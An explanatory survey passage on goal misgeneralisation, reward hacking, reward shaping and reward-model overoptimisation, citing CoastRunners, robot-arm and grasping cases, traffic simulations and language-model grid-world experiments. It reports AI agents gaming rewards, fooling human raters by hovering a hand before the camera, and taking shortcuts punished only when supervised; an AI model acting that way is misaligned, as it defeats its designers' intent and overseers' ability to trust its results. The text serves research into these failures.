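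The rule a system learns also depends on its earlier training. Some of Brown and Young's agents learned to pursue one object and then a second. They often kept a preference for features of the first object even when the second didn't share them, and the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A simple mathematical model of how preferences develop predicted much of the agents' behaviour. This suggests that the choice of rule isn't arbitrary, though so far the evidence comes from toy mazes.

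Chance can also affect how well a classifier works on unfamiliar images. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets things like the network's starting values. All 50 were about 75.9% accurate on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated photographs the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The researchers also trained ten networks to detect eye disease from pictures of the retina. Two of these predicted probabilities about equally reliably on pictures from four familiar types of camera, but their reliability differed markedly on a fifth type.

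Random seeds also affected how much language models relied on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of a BERT-based system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. All the versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on the ordinary test. They then measured how closely each version's associations between jobs and gender followed American employment statistics, and the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer who chose among these versions by accuracy would have chosen the strength of the stereotype more or less at random.

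Chance mattered less in CoinRun, where agents trained with different seeds behaved consistently. Retraining a model with several seeds can therefore reveal that a rule is underspecified, but agreement among the copies doesn't show that they learned the intended rule.

### Adding cases that separate the rules

The simplest fix is to add training cases where the rules lead to different actions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region in one corner, and the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

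In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why rare cases may have little effect on what an agent learns. If the cheese is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward. Ordinary training maximises average reward and may stop before removing such a small loss. In two of their three games, agents trained this way generalised properly only once about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, 1% was enough.

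One proposal is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. The corner-seeking agent has no regret in 99 levels and a great deal in the hundredth, so training concentrates on that one. In the game with cheese in the corner, this worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. But the method needs a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the game with keys and chests, one version estimated this from the agent's own past results and did worse than ordinary training. The method also can't select levels that separate the goals if those levels never occur and the program can't create them.

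The equivalent for hospitals is to train on images from more places. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that preliminary training on unlabelled images from several sites raised the AUC at an unfamiliar site by about 0.095. Suppressing the signals that identified the site also helped, but not reliably. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison on four public datasets in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of dataset. This suggests that a better design alone won't solve the problem.

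Extra sources also have to be balanced. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of another kind of medical imaging, says that adding devices may reduce the risk of bias only if each is well represented among both sick and healthy patients. In Zech's artificial datasets, the network's advantage on its own hospitals disappeared when both had the same rate of pneumonia, which supports this.

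Language models can learn the wrong pattern from examples that are too uniform, even when the examples are only in the prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large DeepMind model, ten sample dialogues that each included questions about the values of two unknown variables before the answer to a sum. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it produced the question "What's 6?" Every example had included a question before the answer, so the examples fitted the rule "ask first" as well as the rule "ask for what is missing".

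In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib (2025) found that language models also learn to associate sentence structures with subjects, and that these associations can override the meaning of a request. For instance, if most geography questions in the training data had one grammatical pattern, a model might treat an unrelated question with that pattern as a geography question. The effect appeared in OLMo-2, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. Shaib recommends varying the sentence structures within each subject in the training data.

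### Is this only ordinary failure on unfamiliar data?

Every trained model can fail on data unlike its training data. Goal misgeneralisation is one form of this failure, and its consequences can be worse than if the model had simply lost its competence. Shah and colleagues compared the two in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with an expert partner it could follow. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still navigated around the obstacles well, but it followed the partner and incurred repeated penalties.

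An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. This one followed the wrong partner and accumulated a large negative score, even though it could observe each penalty as it happened. Better navigation would only have helped it follow that partner more closely.

"Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require a desire or an internal representation of a goal. The description is useful if it predicts what an agent will do next. Brown and Young tested this by offering their maze agents pairs of objects that the agents had never encountered together in training. They scored each object using an agent's choices in some of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so its choices were more predictable than those of an agent that had merely broken down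 would have been.

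## A racing game in which points replaced winning

The agents in CoinRun learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, but in the boat-racing game CoastRunners the reward itself was faulty. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that outscored human players without finishing the race.

Most people take the aim of CoastRunners to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning.

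The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a game lasts at most 180 seconds. The full course takes 120 seconds and has 40 targets worth 10 points each. Crossing the finishing line earns another 100 points and ends the game, so a boat that finishes gets 500. Another boat hits five targets in the first 20 seconds and then turns into the lagoon, where a lap takes 5 seconds and hits three targets. By the end of the game it has

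$$50 + \frac{160}{5} \times 30 = 1{,}010 \text{ points}.$$

The designer could make finishing the better choice by raising the prize above 610 points. If the game lasted 360 seconds, though, the prize would have to be above 1,690. Whatever the prize, a long enough game makes circling worth more, because the targets keep coming back.

OpenAI suggested several ways to avoid writing the reward by hand. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, or people could rate its attempts. An agent could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. OpenAI warned that this last method could also go wrong. If most racing games give only a small penalty for driving off the road, an agent might treat it as unimportant where the stakes are higher.

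### Why points along the way invite loops

Giving points before the finish helps because an agent that starts by steering at random will almost never complete a course, so it would learn almost nothing from a prize for finishing alone. Adding smaller rewards to guide the agent towards the goal is called reward shaping.

Researchers knew about the danger long before CoastRunners. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides, quotes their account and gives a simpler case. Each move along a short road loses 1 point, and reaching the end earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in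 the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. Each step forward and back therefore gains 1 point, so an agent with enough time can score more by repeating them than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for moving from $s$ to $s'$ according to the change:

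$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, as in the thermostat's objective. Adding this bonus to any reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whichever potentials the designer picks. The paper also proved that any other kind of bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Adding up the bonuses over a run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ shows why this works:

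$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the bonuses around a loop that returns to its starting state sum to zero. With discounting, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero as the run goes on, provided the potentials are bounded, so the total bonus over an endless run is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does.

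On Klassen's road, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gains 3 points, but a step back now loses 3. After the points deducted for moving, going forward and back loses 2 points instead of gaining 1.

The same repair works for the invented boat. Suppose the designer drops the points for targets, keeps the 100 points for finishing, and sets a potential that rises by 10 at each of 40 markers along the course. A boat that finishes earns 500 points, 400 from the markers and 100 for finishing. A boat that turns off at the fifth marker has earned 50. Its 32 laps of the lagoon add nothing, because it loses on one side whatever potential it gains on the other.

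A game that ends needs one more precaution, because the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the run stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The right exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the wrong one has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a potential of zero and there is no discounting, the right exit is worth 110 points and the wrong one 1,000. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops. In the race, the boat that finishes then gives back 400 points at the line and keeps 100, and the boat in the lagoon gives back its 50 when time runs out and keeps nothing.

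The bonuses no longer affect the totals, but they still help the agent learn because they arrive early. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some common learning methods, the bonuses have the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's first estimates of how good each state is. A poor choice of potential can therefore slow learning, even though it can't change which policy is best.

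The theorem guarantees only that shaping will preserve the best behavior under the designer's original reward. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), presents CoastRunners as a case of badly designed shaping, but OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing. If the targets were the only source of points, replacing them with a potential would give every route the same total reward, so the designer would first have to specify a reward for winning.

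### Loopholes that are not loops

By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming, and many had nothing to do with repeated points.

Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down. The designers could have prevented this by also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to be aligned, but such conditions are easy to overlook until an agent violates them.

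In another example, a fault in a simulator let a robot that was supposed to learn to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. The designer had made a mistaken assumption about the physics, which they may never have written down. In a third case, the reward came from people judging whether a robot hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp. The next section covers the problems with human feedback.

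Discouraging surprising solutions would be a poor remedy. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same search for new ways to score produced Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to distinguish such moves from the flipped block, so the designer has to judge whether a new solution achieves the task's purpose.

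### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

A reward can also fail because it covers only some of the things that people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a world in which people value several attributes but the proxy counts only some of them. They proved that if optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. This happens because the attributes compete for limited resources, so the system can raise the proxy by shifting resources from omitted attributes to counted ones.

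Suppose a boatyard has 16 days to divide between making a boat fast and making it safe. The buyer's satisfaction is the square root of the days spent on speed plus the square root of the days spent on safety, so each extra day on either adds less satisfaction than the one before. The proxy counts only speed.

| Days on speed | Days on safety | Proxy | Buyer's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 2.00 | 5.46 |
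| 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The proxy and the buyer's satisfaction both rise from the first row to the second, which might persuade the yard that the proxy is sound. After that, the proxy keeps rising while satisfaction falls. The eventual loss depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. A yard that could also remove safety equipment already on the boat would do more harm than one that only stopped adding it.

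*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) notes that the result depends on diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs. These are common in economics, but not every task has them. If two attributes don't compete for anything, raising one doesn't have to lower the other.

### Sudden failures as agents improve

The boatyard's loss is gradual, but reward hacking can also appear abruptly. Pan and others (2022), whose experiments Skalse and colleagues summarise, wrote faulty rewards by hand for several simulated tasks. Training on these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. On some training curves, the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

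This can happen when a loophole takes skill to use. In the invented race, suppose the agent steers so badly that a lap of the lagoon takes 20 seconds. It can complete eight laps and earn 290 points, so finishing, which earns 500, is better. With practice the lap time falls to 11 seconds, and circling earns 470. At 10 seconds it earns 530. That last one-second improvement changes the best policy from finishing the race to circling, and someone testing the less skilled agent would have had no warning.

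Krakovna and colleagues argue that writing the reward correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve. A weaker algorithm may come closer to the intended behaviour because it can't find a more intricate way to earn reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running animal that researchers had used for years. A better-optimised agent discovered cartwheeling and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator.

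### When is a pair of rewards hackable?

These examples are easy to recognise after the fact. Skalse and colleagues wanted a definition that would show in advance whether a proxy was safe to optimise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total of two rewards under the policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

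In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. In CoastRunners, for example, switching from finishing the race to circling raises one reward, the score, and lowers the other, success in the race.

The paper illustrates the definition with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because a plan that scores higher on it never cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving something out can be harmless, as long as the omitted parts together aren't worth more than any one part the proxy includes.

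That robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Most trained agents have stochastic policies, which assign a probability to each action, and the result is much less encouraging for them. Suppose a boat can finish the race, stop halfway or stay at the start. Its owner gives half credit for getting halfway, but the proxy rewards only finishing.

| Policy | Owner's value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 10 | 10 |
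| Stop halfway | 5 | 0 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Finish with probability 0.4, otherwise stay | 4 | 4 |

With only the first three policies, the pair is unhackable. The proxy gives the second and third the same score, but it never scores a worse policy above a better one. Adding the fourth makes the pair hackable, because the proxy scores it above stopping halfway even though the owner prefers stopping halfway.

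Skalse and colleagues proved that when every stochastic policy is available, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Probabilities can vary by tiny amounts, so if a useful proxy leaves out a difference that matters to the owner, some mixture of policies will exploit the omission. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, nor does considering only policies that are almost deterministic.

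This problem can be avoided by allowing only a finite number of policies. For any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, the paper shows that some useful proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. The smaller the set, the less such a guarantee covers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected reward is not hackable relative to two policies, a reference policy and the one that is optimal for the corrected reward, but this leaves out all the other policies that training might pass through.

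### A definition that starts from ordinary behaviour

One could object that this definition counts cases nobody would worry about. A boat that finishes four races in ten isn't much worse than one that always stops halfway, and preferring the first hardly looks like a loophole. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict". They note that a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value often does no harm, because training is unlikely to produce it. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later definitions could ignore small disagreements or account for how likely training is to produce each policy.

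Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin instead with how designers choose a proxy. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, called the base policy, and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. The paper therefore counts a reward as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy did:

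$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

This rules out rewards that were never reasonable. For example, optimising the exact opposite of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would call that exploiting a proxy. It also means a merely mediocre result isn't reward hacking.

The paper's main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which is normally higher when commutes are shorter. When the self-driving cars were trained on the proxy, they blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, but the cars stuck on the ramps had commutes of unlimited length.

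Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, which suggests penalising an agent for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee for this. Let $r$ be the correlation, and let $\chi^2$ measure how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. Measuring each reward in standard deviations under the base policy,

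$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the correlation is 0.8, a policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy with a $\chi^2$ of 1 must gain at least 0.375 in true reward. For a policy that gains 1.1 on the proxy with a $\chi^2$ of 4, the lower limit is −0.125, so the higher proxy score doesn't guarantee an improvement in true reward.

The experiments compared this penalty with a penalty on unusual actions, which is closer to what chatbot developers use. The table gives the true reward, in thousands, for traffic and for a simulated diabetes patient whose proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Numbers closer to zero are better.

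| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the disaster on the roads. Only the broader one helped the patient, because giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action that can leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The figures are for each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward would have to choose the strength another way.

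The definition also depends on the base policy. If the base policy is human play, the boat in CoastRunners was reward hacking, because most players try to finish the race and the boat did not. If the base policy steered at random and never finished, the same circling might not count, because the boat would have done no worse in the race than the base policy. Skalse's definition avoids this dependence, but it classes almost every proxy as hackable. Laidlaw's comparison is more informative for a designer improving a system that already works reasonably well.

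### The boat race with language models

In 2017 Leike and others made a set of simple grid worlds for testing safety, including a small version of the boat problem. The agent moves around a circular track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It can also earn points by repeatedly stepping on and off a single arrow tile. The program records the agent's reward and, separately, a hidden score for how well the agent does what the designers wanted.

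In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave these worlds to language models as text. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's identity and the possible moves, but not the aim. GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two cells, and continued even after its reasoning mentioned the oscillation. It averaged a reward of 9.43 and a hidden score of 12.66. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track and averaged a reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42.

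GPT-5-mini's loop therefore earned less than proper laps on both measures, so it looks more like a failure to understand the task than a clever exploit. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, closing more than half the gap to the Thinking model. They conclude that the missing instructions weren't the main problem, since the Thinking model scored higher even without them. But the missing instructions clearly accounted for much of the Instruct model's low score.

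The training experiments are stronger evidence of reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the reward and the hidden score, with no such gap between the two. After training on the boat race, the two largest models earned about 22 points of reward by stepping back and forth, but their hidden scores were near zero.

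The paper attributes this to a lack of exploration, because the models found the nearest source of points at once and never tried a full lap. Its figures suggest that the reward was also at fault. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned about 24 points by driving laps, hardly more than the trained models earned from the loop, so even a model that tried both might have had little reason to switch. With a potential-based bonus, stepping back and forth would have earned no net points.

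Several attempts to encourage exploration also failed in another of the worlds, where a shortcut is punished only when a supervisor is present. Prompting the models to consider unexplored areas delayed their use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it. Showing them ten of their past steps instead of two made no difference. A mild bonus for randomness had no effect, and one ten times stronger made their output incoherent. The models were small by current standards, and later sections cover reward hacking in much larger ones.

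A good hidden score could also be misleading. One world tests whether an agent will accept being switched off when it reaches a certain tile, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, around the maximum. But its reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. The model moved straight onto the tile and, once shut down, inferred that it must have picked the object up.

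## What happens when a learned reward model is optimised too far

A chatbot's reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between answers. Nobody can check this network line by line for loopholes, whereas the designers of CoastRunners could read the rule that awarded its points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a chatbot is optimised more strongly for a high score from such a model. Its answers improve at first, but beyond a certain point they get worse while the score keeps rising, which the paper calls overoptimisation.

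### A large model in place of people

Tracking this effect with human judges would take a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a model instead. This "gold" reward model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers treated its scores as the truth and used them to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labelled pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked them against the gold score.

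They optimised for the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers to a question and they keep the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the chatbot. In reinforcement learning, they train the chatbot with the proxy's score as the reward. The table shows some answers that best-of-n selection produced for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

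| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Among ten answers, the proxy gave the right one the highest score, but among a hundred it gave a much higher score to another answer, whose gold score was below zero. Gold scores for a single question jump around like this, but their average over many questions forms a smooth curve.

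### How far the chatbot has moved

To draw that curve, the researchers needed a measure of how hard they had optimised. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a kind of distance between the starting model and the optimised one. For each answer $y$, it compares the probability $\pi(y)$ after optimisation with the probability $\pi_0(y)$ before, and averages over the answers that the optimised model gives:

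$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

If a chatbot used to choose evenly among four answers and now always gives the same one, the KL divergence of its new behaviour from its old is log 4, or about 1.39. For best-of-n selection, the usual formula for the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the square root of the KL divergence, which they called $d$. It is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers, 2.4 for the best of 1,000 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

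The square root is a natural choice because the gain from perfect selection grows roughly in proportion to $d$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compare selection to picking the largest of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution. For large $n$, the largest draw is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence, $d^2$, is close to $\log n$.

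### Where the curves peak

With an imperfect proxy, the gold score first rises in this way and then bends downwards. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit it well. They set the starting model's average score to zero, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model and the method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

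The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n selection, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta$ times that distance.

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n selection, choosing from six answers per question gives $d = 1$ and a gold score of 0.75. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 answers. Choosing from 22,000 answers gives $d = 3$ and a gold score of 0.75 again, even though the proxy score is higher.

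The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning also moved the chatbot much further in KL divergence from its starting point, so equal divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimisation in the two methods. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

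### Larger reward models and more data

As the size of the proxy increased, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Making the chatbot larger had less effect. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger chatbot to overoptimise sooner.

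More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad and colleagues proposed one. They proved an upper limit on the gain for a simplified world in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

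$$\text{gain} \ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets limits the gain. The chatbot gains nothing from moving further from the starting model if the data are insufficient to distinguish good answers from bad, or from more data if it isn't allowed to move. A developer should therefore let $K$ grow roughly as the logarithm of $M$.

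The returns to data diminish quickly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which would raise the best achievable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern on newer models, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the researchers added noise to the judgements. The results for that proxy therefore clearly show diminishing returns, but they don't show which formula is correct.

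### The gold model's own mistakes

The gold model scored the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, although the sponge is the usual answer to the riddle. The gold model was itself trained on people's choices and had its own errors, which Gao and colleagues describe as the main limitation of their work. Their experiment measured the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want, which includes the human raters' biases discussed in the next section. They also warn that the gold and proxy models may have made similar mistakes, in which case the results might not carry over to human judges.

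*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that don't use a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. This suggests that a separate reward model isn't the cause of overoptimisation.

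However, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter judge are also models, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. The rise and fall has now appeared with several artificial judges, but we can't tell from these experiments at what distance human judges would start to find the answers worse.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law predicts that a proxy will stop working once someone optimises it, but does not explain why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

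Regressional failure comes from ordinary noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best. Now suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with an average of 0 and the same variance. If an answer scores 2, what quality should one expect? Quality and error have the same distribution and add up to 2, so neither can be expected to supply more than the other. The expected quality is 1. For normal distributions with other variances, quality supplies a share of the score equal to its share of the variance:

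$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

An answer that scores 4 still has a higher expected quality than one that scores 2. This kind of noise makes the proxy overestimate quality, but it can't make the gold score fall, so something else must have caused the fall in the experiment.

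In extremal failure, optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Gao and colleagues think this mechanism accounts for most of the $\beta$ term and is the main reason their curves turn down. The proxy had learned from the starting model's answers, and heavy optimisation produced answers unlike them. Gao and colleagues see the smaller $\beta$ of large reward models as a sign that these models handle unfamiliar answers better.

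Causal failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing what used to make it informative. A teacher who coaches pupils in exam technique raises their marks, but the marks are then a worse guide to what the pupils know. In adversarial failure, another party with its own goals exploits the measure. In the standard story, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Gao and colleagues believed their models weren't capable of adversarial strategies, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that are.

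### When a few errors are enormous

The reassuring result about noise depends on how the noise is distributed. The table compares two invented reward models. In both cases, the quality of answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The first model makes normally distributed errors, also with a standard deviation of 1. The second scores answers exactly right, except that it mistakenly adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, chosen without regard to quality.

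| Lowest score accepted | Average quality with normal errors | Average quality with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.13 |

The second reward model is better at first. But only about 3 answers in 100,000 have a quality of 4 or more, while the model mistakenly scores 100 in 100,000 too highly. Once an answer needs a score of 4 to be accepted, nearly all the accepted answers are ones the model overrated, and their average quality is close to that of a randomly chosen answer.

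An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Such an error can lift answers over a score threshold so high that real quality would almost never reach it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted answers falls back to the average without selection as the threshold rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, and has a thicker tail than quality, higher scores can mean worse answers among those that score highest.

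Limiting the KL divergence doesn't prevent this. Suppose one answer in a million contains a phrase that the reward model mistakenly gives 10,000 points. If a chatbot learns to use the phrase in one answer in a thousand, its average reward goes up by about 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the other 999 answers are the same as before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. The $\chi^2$ measure in Laidlaw's guarantee, described in the previous section, is more sensitive to such a change and would be about 1.

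Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. For text written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score, but found nothing worth exploiting. A chatbot that used the best text they found in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points and reach a KL divergence of 13.35.

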